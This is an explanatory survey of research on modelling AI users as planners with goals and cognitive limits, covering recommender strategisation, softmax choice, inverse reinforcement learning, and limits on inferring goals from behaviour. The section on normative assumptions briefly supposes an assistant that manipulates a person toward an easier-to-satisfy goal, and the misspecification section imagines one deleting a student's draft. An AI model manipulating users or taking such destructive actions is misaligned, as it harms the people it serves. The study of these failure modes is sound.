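# Modelling AI users as decision-makers with goals and limited cognitive capacity

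## What does it mean to treat the user of an AI system as an active decision-maker?

A user model is a computer system's representation of the person using it. The system uses it to explain what the person has done, predict what they will do next, and adapt. For example, a tutoring program might pick an easier exercise, or a shop might put a different book on its front page. Researchers have built user models since the late 1970s. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the subject back to some rather different early projects. Perrault and colleagues wanted a computer to work out a speaker's beliefs and goals from a dialogue. Rich built Grundy, a program that recommended novels by matching each reader to a stereotype.

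Most later work followed Grundy's approach. Online shops of the late 1990s tailored their offers to purchase histories, and from the late 2010s deep neural networks made predictions from much larger records. Gena argues in *Mind Modeling* that nearly all of these methods infer preferences or traits from behaviour, without an explicit account of the mental states that produced it.

### The passive user and the user who plans

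Recommender systems, the programs that choose the next song, video or product, show the passive model most plainly. The user has tastes. The system shows an item, the user reacts, and the system records the reaction as data about the tastes. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, spell out the assumption underneath: how a user reacts depends on the item alone, and not on the algorithm that picked it. Write $Z_t$ for the item shown at step $t$, $B$ for a possible response, and $U(B, Z_t)$ for what the user gets out of that response. The passive user (Cen and colleagues say "naive") chooses

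$$B_t = \arg\max_{B} U(B, Z_t),$$

which is just the best response for right now. The future appears nowhere in the formula, so a "like" means liking and a skip means not liking. Systems built this way can work very well. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, want to move beyond the passive model, and even they call such methods highly successful in recommendation.

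But people do plan around these systems. A Spotify listener may skip a "guilty pleasure" song that they enjoy because they expect that playing it once will lead to a run of similar songs. Cen and colleagues also model this user, as someone who chooses a whole rule of behaviour to maximise the sum of $U$ over $T$ steps, given what they believe about the algorithm. When $T = 1$, the formula is the same as the one for a passive user, so in this model a passive user is a planner who looks only one step ahead.

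To test whether real people behave like this, the same researchers gave 750 participants a custom music player and told different groups different things about it. Participants who heard that the algorithm mainly uses "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who heard that it mainly uses listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adapting their behaviour in this way on the platforms they normally use. Participants' behaviour also changed depending on whether they expected personal recommendations at the end of the study, which is hard to explain as a wish to please the experimenters. The size of the effect outside a laboratory is less certain, because few platforms tell users which actions their algorithms use.

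An active user, as the term is used here, is one whom the system models as choosing actions to reach a goal. "Active" can also describe a user who gives the system commands. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025), for example, proposes a recommender that accepts commands in plain language. This gives users a better way to communicate with the system, but it doesn't determine what the system assumes about them. Chat assistants already take instructions in plain language, yet Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) find in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that these assistants still tend to treat a user's intent as "pre-specified, coherent, and stable".

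### A chemist who cannot say what they want

*Modeling needs user modeling* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) makes the fullest case for treating users as active decision-makers. It is a perspective article with no experiments of its own, and it focuses mostly on scientists building models of data. Existing software already helps these users a great deal when they can specify the task exactly. Often they can't, so they try something, look at the result, revise their idea of what they want, and try again. Few tools help with this process.

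Their running example is drug design. A chemist wants a molecule with certain properties, and current software requires the chemist to list those properties first. Even experts do not know all of them, or know them only implicitly, so the list is imprecise and the software optimises the wrong thing. An assistant that suggested good directions to explore could help the chemist specify the properties precisely.

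*Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022) describes a partial version of this assistant. The system builds on a program that generates molecules to maximise a scoring function, which chemists normally tune by hand over many rounds. It instead shows the chemist molecules one at a time, collects a judgement on each, and infers the scoring function from the answers. Most of the tests used a simulated chemist. In the one human trial, a medicinal chemist who was also a co-author rated 100 molecules in each of three runs. The average predicted activity of the generated molecules rose from 0.18 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one run did not improve.

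That is a real gain, and it came from a passive user model. Sundin and colleagues assume that the chemist has a fixed "tacit inner scoring function" and reports its scores with some noise. A chemist who gave a mediocre molecule a high score to steer the program towards a promising family of molecules would mislead it.

Çelikok and colleagues think a better assistant needs a user model with three features. First, the user has a goal and plans towards it. The goal may be tacit: the user may not know what is feasible, may lack the words, or may want to save the effort of spelling everything out. Any unstated detail allows shortcut solutions that the user would reject, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the user's actions.

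The user also has limited cognitive capacity. A person cannot examine every possible sequence of outcomes before acting, as an agent with infinite resources could, so they examine a small subset and ignore, for instance, whatever seems too improbable. Cognitive scientists call behaviour computationally rational if it is the best available within such limits. The chemist in the example knows one type of molecule well and works by making small changes to it, and may not want to be distracted by a completely different type, even one that is better in theory. An assistant that did not account for these limits could conclude that the chemist dislikes every other type. Çelikok and colleagues base this point on an impossibility theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, according to which an observer who does not know how a person plans cannot infer the person's goal from their behaviour. Ignoring the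 user's limits can also do practical harm. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that an assistant that merely suggests the best action for the task can leave people worse off than they would be with no assistant.

Finally, the user applies theory of mind to the assistant, interpreting its actions as steps towards a goal, as people do with each other. A chemist who cannot see the purpose of a suggestion will probably reject it, however good it is.

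The claim that the user has a goal is the most contestable part of this view. Jo and colleagues argue that people often come to an AI system without a well-formed goal and build one while using it. Someone who asks for life advice because they feel unproductive may in fact be burnt out, yet have no request for burnout advice in mind for the assistant to uncover. If this is right, methods that treat intent as hidden but stable assume a goal that the user has not yet formed. Çelikok and colleagues partly concede this by listing changing goals among the open problems. The objection seems stronger for essays and life advice than for drug design, where the chemist can at least recognise a good molecule on sight.

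### Four levels of user model

Çelikok and colleagues sort user models by how much reasoning they attribute to the user:

- Level 0: the user pursues no goal and serves as a passive source of data.
- Level 1: the user pursues a goal but does not think of the AI as pursuing one.
- Level 2: the user pursues a goal and understands that the AI is pursuing one too.
- Level 3: the user understands, in addition, that the AI will interpret the user's actions as steps towards a goal.

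In drug design, a level 0 assistant suggests the changes to a molecule that score best by its own criteria. A level 1 assistant tries to infer the chemist's goal and suggests changes that serve it, though the chemist may not see why they do. A level 2 assistant accounts for how the chemist sees the assistant, for example by drawing the molecule so that the benefit of a change is visible. Most existing systems, including recommenders, are at level 0. Modelling a listener who skips a favourite song to protect future recommendations requires level 2 or higher.

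The 2019 paper by the same group numbers its levels differently, from L1 to L4. L1 is a fixed model that learns nothing during the interaction, L2 is a passive profile learned from data, L3 models a user who plans but treats the system as unchanging, and L4 models a user who plans knowing that the system adapts. The ordinary recommender is therefore level 0 in the 2023 scheme and L2 in the 2019 one. The other levels match only loosely, because L1 can include an elaborate cognitive model with a known goal, and the 2023 scheme has no separate level for that.

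A higher-level user model can make a system perform worse if it doesn't match the user. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) simulates a search system that asks its user yes/no questions. A user who plans ahead may answer "yes" about a poor item because that answer will lead to a more useful next question. The system learned faster when its model assumed this kind of steering and the user did steer. When the model assumed steering but the user just reported their tastes, the system did markedly worse than one with the plain passive model. Mixing the two user models, with weights learned from the data, removed most of this loss.

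### States, policies, rewards and values

Turning these ideas into software requires some vocabulary, nearly all of it from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with making decisions in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions, which the example of the listener with the guilty pleasure can illustrate.

The *state* $s$ is the situation the decision-maker faces, such as the song now playing plus everything the service has recorded so far. An *action* $a$ is something they can do in that state, in this example listening or skipping. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is a number for how good a single step is for the decision-maker. These models represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a reward to every step.

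Reward covers one step only. The long-run value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, adds what the decision-maker can expect afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $V(s')$ is the total reward expected from that state onward, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible next states, and $\gamma$ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards relative to immediate ones.

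Suppose the song is worth 3 to the listener now, but playing it will fill the rest of the session with very similar songs worth only 5 in total. Skipping it is worth 0 now, but the rest of the session will then be worth 10. With $\gamma = 1$, $Q$ is 8 for listening and 10 for skipping, so skipping has the higher long-run value even though listening has the higher immediate reward.

### The softmax choice rule

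People do not reliably take the action with the highest value, so a user model needs a rule for how often they miss. Nearly everyone starts from the softmax choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes as reinforcement learning's default model of stochastic choice:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a')\right)}.$$

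The parameter $\beta$ measures how sensitive the user is to differences in value. At $\beta = 0$ the user picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity the probability that the user picks the best action approaches 1. If two actions have values of 10 and 8, the user picks the better one with probability 0.73 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $\beta = 2$. Only the gap between the values matters, so values of 110 and 108 would give the same probabilities. Multiplying every value by four has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by four, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a user cares a lot or chooses carefully.

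*LESS is More* (2020) derives the softmax rule from the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which each option has some desirability and people choose it in proportion to its share of the total. Making desirability an exponential function of reward then yields softmax. Pitis explains why the function should be exponential. Pitis assumes that the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ depend only on the difference in their values, through some function $\psi$. With three options, the odds of $a$ over $b$ multiplied by the odds of $b$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $c$. So $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$ for any two differences $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the only increasing functions with that property are exponentials. Pitis offers this as guidance for designing artificial agents. Softmax fits human users only if their choices meet the same assumption about odds.

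The softmax model of choice is sometimes plainly false. If a user has two equally good options, softmax assigns each a probability of one half. If the first option is listed twice, its two copies together get a probability of two thirds, although nothing about the choice has changed. *LESS is More* discusses this duplicates problem, which is a difficulty for any interface with many near-identical items. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that there are alternatives to softmax, such as random-utility models, in which people maximise utility but their utilities vary from one occasion to the next.

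A deeper limitation is that a single number has to represent every kind of error. When developers train chat models on human comparisons of answers, they typically treat $\beta$ as a fixed measure of how noisy the raters are overall, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). But short-sightedness is different from noise. A listener who weighs only the current song, where listening is worth 3 and skipping 0, listens 82% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. No setting of $\beta$ can reproduce that figure from the long-run values of 8 for listening and 10 for skipping, because softmax never gives the worse of two actions more than an even chance. A short-sighted user makes the same mistake repeatedly, and a model has to represent the short-sightedness itself to predict it.

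### One round of interaction

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, break assistance into rounds. A round involves a task (the inbox, the document, the playlist) and two agents, each with an internal state that the other cannot see directly. It has four steps:

1. The user observes the situation, usually only part of it, and updates their internal state.
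2. The user acts, which changes the task.
3. The assistant observes the result and updates its own internal state.
4. The assistant acts, which changes the task again.

A designer could model the user as part of the assistant's environment, responding to the assistant's actions, instead of as a second agent. Gori and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, users change their behaviour as they get used to an assistant, which violates the learning method's assumption that the environment stays fixed. Second, a good result may hide the assistant's poor choices because the user has learned to work around them. Modelling the user as a second agent requires more computation, and in full generality the two-agent problem is intractable. Designers make it manageable by adding assumptions, for example that they know the form of the user's policy and only need to estimate a few parameters.

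Those missing numbers are what the assistant learns about in step 3. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), for instance, the belief covers the user's fixed cognitive bounds together with their current mental state. Write $\theta$ for the unknowns. After the assistant sees the user take action $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

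$$p(\theta \mid a) \propto p(a \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The term $p(\theta)$ is the old belief, and $p(a \mid \theta)$ is the user model, which gives the probability that a user with those characteristics would have done what this user did. The symbol $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose the service assigns equal probability to three kinds of listener, all with $\beta = 0.5$, and then records a skip. The two kinds who enjoy the song have the values given earlier. For the third kind, who dislike it, playing the song is worth −2 and skipping is worth 0.

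| Kind of listener | Probability of skipping | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the song, weighs only the current song | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Enjoys the song, plans ahead | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Dislikes the song, weighs only the current song | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The skip is strong evidence against the first listener but does not distinguish between the other two. More skips in the same situation would not help, because those two listeners skip equally often. Their goals differ, and so does how far ahead they plan, but the effects of these differences on skipping cancel out. Yet one would be glad to hear the song now and then, while the other never wants to hear it again.

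The two listeners would be easier to tell apart if the service announced that the next play would not affect later recommendations, and the listener believed it. Planning ahead would then no longer be a reason to skip. The listener who enjoys the song would play it with probability 0.82, and the one who dislikes it with probability 0.27, so a single play would shift the odds that the listener enjoys the song from even to about three to one.

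## Why must the user's goal and cognitive limits be modelled together?

When a listener skips a song, a music service has to infer both what the listener likes and how far ahead they plan. A mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other. A small example that can be calculated by hand shows how.

### Two walks to a café

Every morning a person walks to one of two cafés. Café A is two steps away and café B is five. The person likes one of them better, and an assistant on their phone tries to learn which, so that it can recommend one. "Deep" planners look all the way down the road before they set off and head for their favourite. "Shallow" planners look only three steps ahead and head for the best café they can see, even if it is the only one. Both kinds of planner take the wrong road 10% of the time.

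On Monday the person goes to A. Compare two assistants. The *fixed* assistant assumes that everyone plans deeply. A deep planner who likes A would go to A with probability 0.9, and one who likes B would do so with probability 0.1. Starting from even odds, the fixed assistant's belief that the person likes A becomes

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.90.$$

The *joint* assistant treats depth as unknown too, and starts with a probability of one quarter for each of four kinds of user. A shallow planner who likes B cannot see B from five steps away, so this user also goes to A with probability 0.9. The joint assistant's belief that the person likes A is therefore

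$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9}{0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1} = \frac{1.8}{2.8} \approx 0.64.$$

On Tuesday a shortcut opens and B is only three steps away. Every kind of user can now see both cafés, and the person goes to B. For the fixed assistant, the two days together have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the person likes A, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if the person likes B. Its belief falls back to 0.50. The joint assistant does the same multiplication for all four kinds of user:

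| Kind of user | Goes to A on Monday | Goes to B on Tuesday | Product | Belief after Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes A, shallow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Likes A, deep | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Likes B, shallow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Likes B, deep | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 1.08, so its belief that the person likes B is 0.90 / 1.08, or 0.83. Most of that, 0.75, is the probability that the person is a shallow planner who likes B.

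Suppose each assistant makes a recommendation only when it is at least 80% sure. On Monday evening, the fixed assistant recommends A and the joint assistant makes no recommendation. On Tuesday evening, the fixed assistant makes no recommendation, because it must treat one of the two walks as a wrong turn and cannot tell which. The joint assistant recommends B. It can also roughly predict when the recommendation will help, because if B is again five steps away, only a shallow planner needs the reminder.

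More data of the same kind only makes the fixed assistant harder to correct. If the person had walked to A on five mornings with B out of sight, the fixed assistant would give odds of $9^5$, or 59,049 to 1, that they like A. It would then take five walks to a nearby B to bring the odds back to even. After the same five walks to A, the joint assistant would put the probability that they like A at about two thirds, since those walks fit three of its four kinds of user equally well. One walk to a nearby B would then raise its probability that they like B to 0.82.

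### Why behaviour alone cannot separate a goal from a way of planning

The joint assistant relied on its designer's list of four kinds of user. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour, usually avoids having to infer how people plan by assuming that they act optimally apart from some noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that an assistant cannot work out both a person's goal and their way of planning from behaviour alone.

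Their setting favours the observer, who knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, and can therefore predict every action. The observer only has to split the policy into a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goal, and a *planner* $p$, which represents how the person pursues it. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. A pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

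*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and the obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. This is Occam's razor, and it is the usual way around no-free-lunch theorems elsewhere in machine learning. The main result of the paper is that it fails here, because some absurd explanations are also very simple. Applied to the café (and leaving aside the wrong turns), they look like this:

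| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the café-goer |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and returns $\pi$ | Zero everywhere | Has no preferences and just walks |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every action in $\pi$, 0 for all others | Wants exactly these walks and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every action in $\pi$, 0 for all others | Hates exactly these walks and always does what they hate most |
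| The true planner reversed, $-p$ | The true reward negated, $-R$ | Dislikes both cafés, B most of all, and heads for the worst place within three steps |

The reversed planner $-p$ treats every reward function as if it had the opposite sign, so $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If the reward is also reversed, the two reversals cancel. This gives $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits the behaviour perfectly.

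Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function yields the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra lines of code turn that shortest program into one for the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair, so all three pairs are close to the minimum complexity.

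The true pair is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner has to include the size of every effect like this. It also has to specify which behaviour counts as an error, and people disagree about that between cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture, because two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so a person's true goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

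To see how much damage this could do, define *regret* as the value that a policy $\pi'$ loses compared with the best possible policy for the reward function $R$:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi', R) = V^{*}_R - V^{\pi'}_R.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which the assistant's regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This worst-case result does not estimate how often an assistant would incur that much regret.

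### Normative assumptions

To choose between these explanations, the observer needs a belief about which goals people are likely to have, or about what counts as acting sensibly, that does not come from observation alone. One example is that people usually head for things they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a *normative assumption* and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

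More observation cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is also ambiguous, but less so. If the observer knows that someone acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments narrows down their goal. When the planner is unknown, the absurd pairs of planner and goal still fit the person's behaviour perfectly in each new environment.

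Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how naturally this ambiguity can arise. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and calls because the odds are in her favour. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and takes his confidence to mean that he has four tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Seeing how she reasoned might reveal her goal, provided the observer could tell what each part of the reasoning process represented. In practice, we would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. But they point out that we already bring a huge number of normative assumptions to such judgements. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share many of these assumptions.

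The ambiguity is more worrying when the assistant can influence the person it is learning from. If a manipulative advert leads someone to buy a product, a system may conclude that they really like it. The paper shows that a person's behaviour under manipulation is compatible with both a new goal and the old goal pursued badly. If the new goal is much easier to satisfy, an assistant that gives it even a small probability may have a reason to manipulate the person.

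### Joint modelling works within a restricted family

Çelikok and colleagues use this theorem to argue that an assistant must model how the user plans. They also take it to mean that an assistant cannot, in general, infer the user's goal and cognitive limits at the same time. If both claims are true, joint modelling seems necessary but generally impossible.

The theorem is consistent with the café example because it applies "in general", to an observer who allows every conceivable planner, whereas the joint assistant allowed only two. The assistant also made several normative assumptions: that people head for the café they like, have the same favourite and the same depth on both days, and take a wrong turn one time in ten. With these restrictions, two walks were enough to learn a good deal about both unknowns.

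The assistant's conclusion about which café the person likes depends on its starting assumptions. Suppose we add a contrarian twin of each of the four kinds of user to the list. The twin has the opposite favourite and always heads for the less-liked café in view, so it behaves exactly like the original. If the assistant gives all eight equal probability at the start, its belief that the person likes B stays at 0.50 whatever the person does. If it gives the four twins a total of 1%, its belief after Tuesday is 0.99 × 0.83 + 0.01 × 0.17, which is still about 0.83. But no sequence of walks can change that 1%, so the designer has to choose it.

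A model is *identifiable* if different combinations of goal and limits always produce different behaviour in the situations the assistant can observe. In the four-user list, an assistant that observes a user both on days when B is near and on days when B is far can identify the user's favourite café, and also the planning depth of anyone who likes B. It cannot identify the depth of someone who likes A, because A is always two steps away and both kinds of planner can see it. To do that, it would need a day when A is too far for a shallow planner to see but B is not. From Mondays alone, the assistant cannot identify even the favourite, since shallow planners go to A whichever café they like.

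Even when the observer knows the planner exactly, some ambiguity about the goal remains. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is called potential shaping. It adds a bonus to the user's reward when they enter a state and subtracts it when they leave, so the bonuses cancel over a whole sequence of steps and the user's behaviour doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard theorem that, for a softmax-style planner with a known discount factor $\gamma$ and known dynamics, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left. It is harmless as long as the discount factor and the environment stay the same.

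Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices over time face the same identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods alongside those of machine learning, and notes that both fields start by assuming that people maximise expected reward. This assumption can work well. In one example from the survey, Google Maps researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Driving across town is a familiar task, so near-optimal planning is probably a much better assumption there than for a chemist searching for a new molecule.

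The user's beliefs are another unknown. A person might walk past B because they think it is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour can identify an agent's internal model of the world, including its rewards and its beliefs about how things affect each other. It mainly examines which actions are still possible in a new situation, given what the observer doesn't know. This question is also useful for an assistant, which doesn't need to choose between two explanations that call for the same suggestion.

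### What a wrong assumption costs

An assistant must therefore restrict which models of the user it considers, and this restriction may be wrong. *Misspecification* means that none of those models fits the real user.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a model that instead assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that acted on this inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

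A model that ignores cognitive limits can still fit the data well, which makes the mistake hard to notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention, who may not take account of every patch of ice on the road. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that drivers take account of everything, but the paper points out that it may still find a reward function that matches their behaviour. The paper also tests a version that can add a bonus for driving over ice, which would misrepresent limited attention as a preference for ice.

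Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran simulations to measure how much such errors matter overall. They altered one part at a time of the equation that an optimal planner uses to calculate long-run value. This produced simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, convinced that they could control chance events, and so on. A program then used each simulated person's behaviour to calculate the probability of every candidate reward function. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, and even what people say they want may be biased.

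When the program had the right model of the bias, it could often learn more easily from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In small random decision problems, this was true for at least one setting of every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses. The driving simulation shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they cared about speed, so the merge revealed almost nothing about their preferences. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged in the same way if speed mattered little to them, but swerved off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. Observing the short-sighted driver yielded 0.70 units of information about the reward function, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.004 for the far-sighted one.

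When the program wrongly assumed ordinary softmax noise, the result reversed. Its conclusions could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting beliefs. The same thing happens to the fixed assistant in the café example on Monday. If the person really likes B, the probability it assigns to that falls from 0.50 to 0.10 after it watches them. The joint assistant's probability falls only to 0.36 on Monday, and it recovers on Tuesday.

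Chan and colleagues also found that the model of the bias does not have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming softmax noise. So did assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting of the future when the person actually stops looking ahead after a fixed number of steps. This is encouraging for user modelling, but the simulations tested one bias at a time, and real people have several at once.

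### How accurate does the user model have to be?

Researchers have disputed whether small errors in the user model always lead to small errors in the inferred goal. If they did, designers could improve their models step by step and expect steady progress.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. If the aim is only to find which policies are best for the user, the softmax model gives the right answer for anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. This covers many kinds of noise, but it excludes people who reliably prefer a worse action, as a short-sighted person can. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, softmax tolerates only errors in the parameter $\beta$.

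*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a program can infer a very wrong goal even when its model of a person is almost right. For any set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true goal is very far from the inferred one. They do this by giving the person a strong bias towards precisely the actions that the program observed. They think such a case is unlikely to occur in practice.

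The good news is a bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then, on average over data sets and over the states that the person visits,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies differ, so halving the error in the user model halves the bound on the error in the goal. The bound requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, and $c$ measures how strongly. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that doesn't meet even this requirement.

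For short-sighted users, they also bound the difference between the policies in terms of the error in the discount factor. This bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 720, far too large to be useful. The result does guarantee that the error shrinks to zero as the model improves.

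Their experiments fit the optimistic view. In one, ten people played a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate these players, then mixed it with a near-optimal player in varying proportions to get user models of varying accuracy. The closer the user model was to the imitation model, the smaller the error in the inferred goal. However, the goal in this game was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

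Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. A tiny reward function and its negative are very close by that measure, yet they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that equals 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies identically. Errors in $\beta$ are still harmless by this measure. But if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated. The same is true if the model is slightly wrong about how actions affect the environment.

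Potential shaping explains how a tiny error can do this. The bonus for entering a state cancels out only if its discount factor matches the user's. If the bonus uses $\gamma_1$ and the user applies $\gamma_2$, every visit to a state $s'$ leaves a residue of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$. With factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this is only a hundredth of $\Phi(s')$ in size, but $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. If $\Phi(s')$ is 1,000, each visit leaves a residue of 10 in size, enough to outweigh a real reward of 1. The discount factor is one way to represent how far ahead a person looks, so a slight error about the user's foresight can in principle ruin the inferred goal.

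The two groups answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask what an assistant can guarantee when the user's goal could be any reward function, including ones with enormous bonuses that almost cancel. Hong and colleagues ask what happens on average within a small family of goals where the data single out one answer. A designer can move from the first situation towards the second by restricting the goals that the assistant considers, and Skalse and Abate agree that this might avoid some of their negative results. But the true goal has to be in the restricted set. This is easy to arrange when the goal is the position of a landing pad or a choice between two cafés, but much harder when it is what a chemist wants from a molecule.

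### Learning the planner from data

An assistant could learn from examples how a user plans, instead of assuming a particular bias. Shah and colleagues tested this in simulation. Their program received 8,000 demonstrations in small grid worlds, from demonstrators that were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and so on, with and without noise. It trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrators' planning and inferred the rewards they were pursuing.

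The program needed extra assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues always assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because a reversed planner with negated rewards fits the demonstrator's behaviour equally well. So they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the program is given the rewards for some of the tasks. They scored each method by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goal.

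| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax | 79.7% |
| Learned, with known rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem's effect in practice. When the model did not assume near-optimality, its inferred goals were almost worthless, yet it predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the other versions did. For an optimal demonstrator in new mazes, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Accurately predicting a user's actions is therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred the user's goals correctly.

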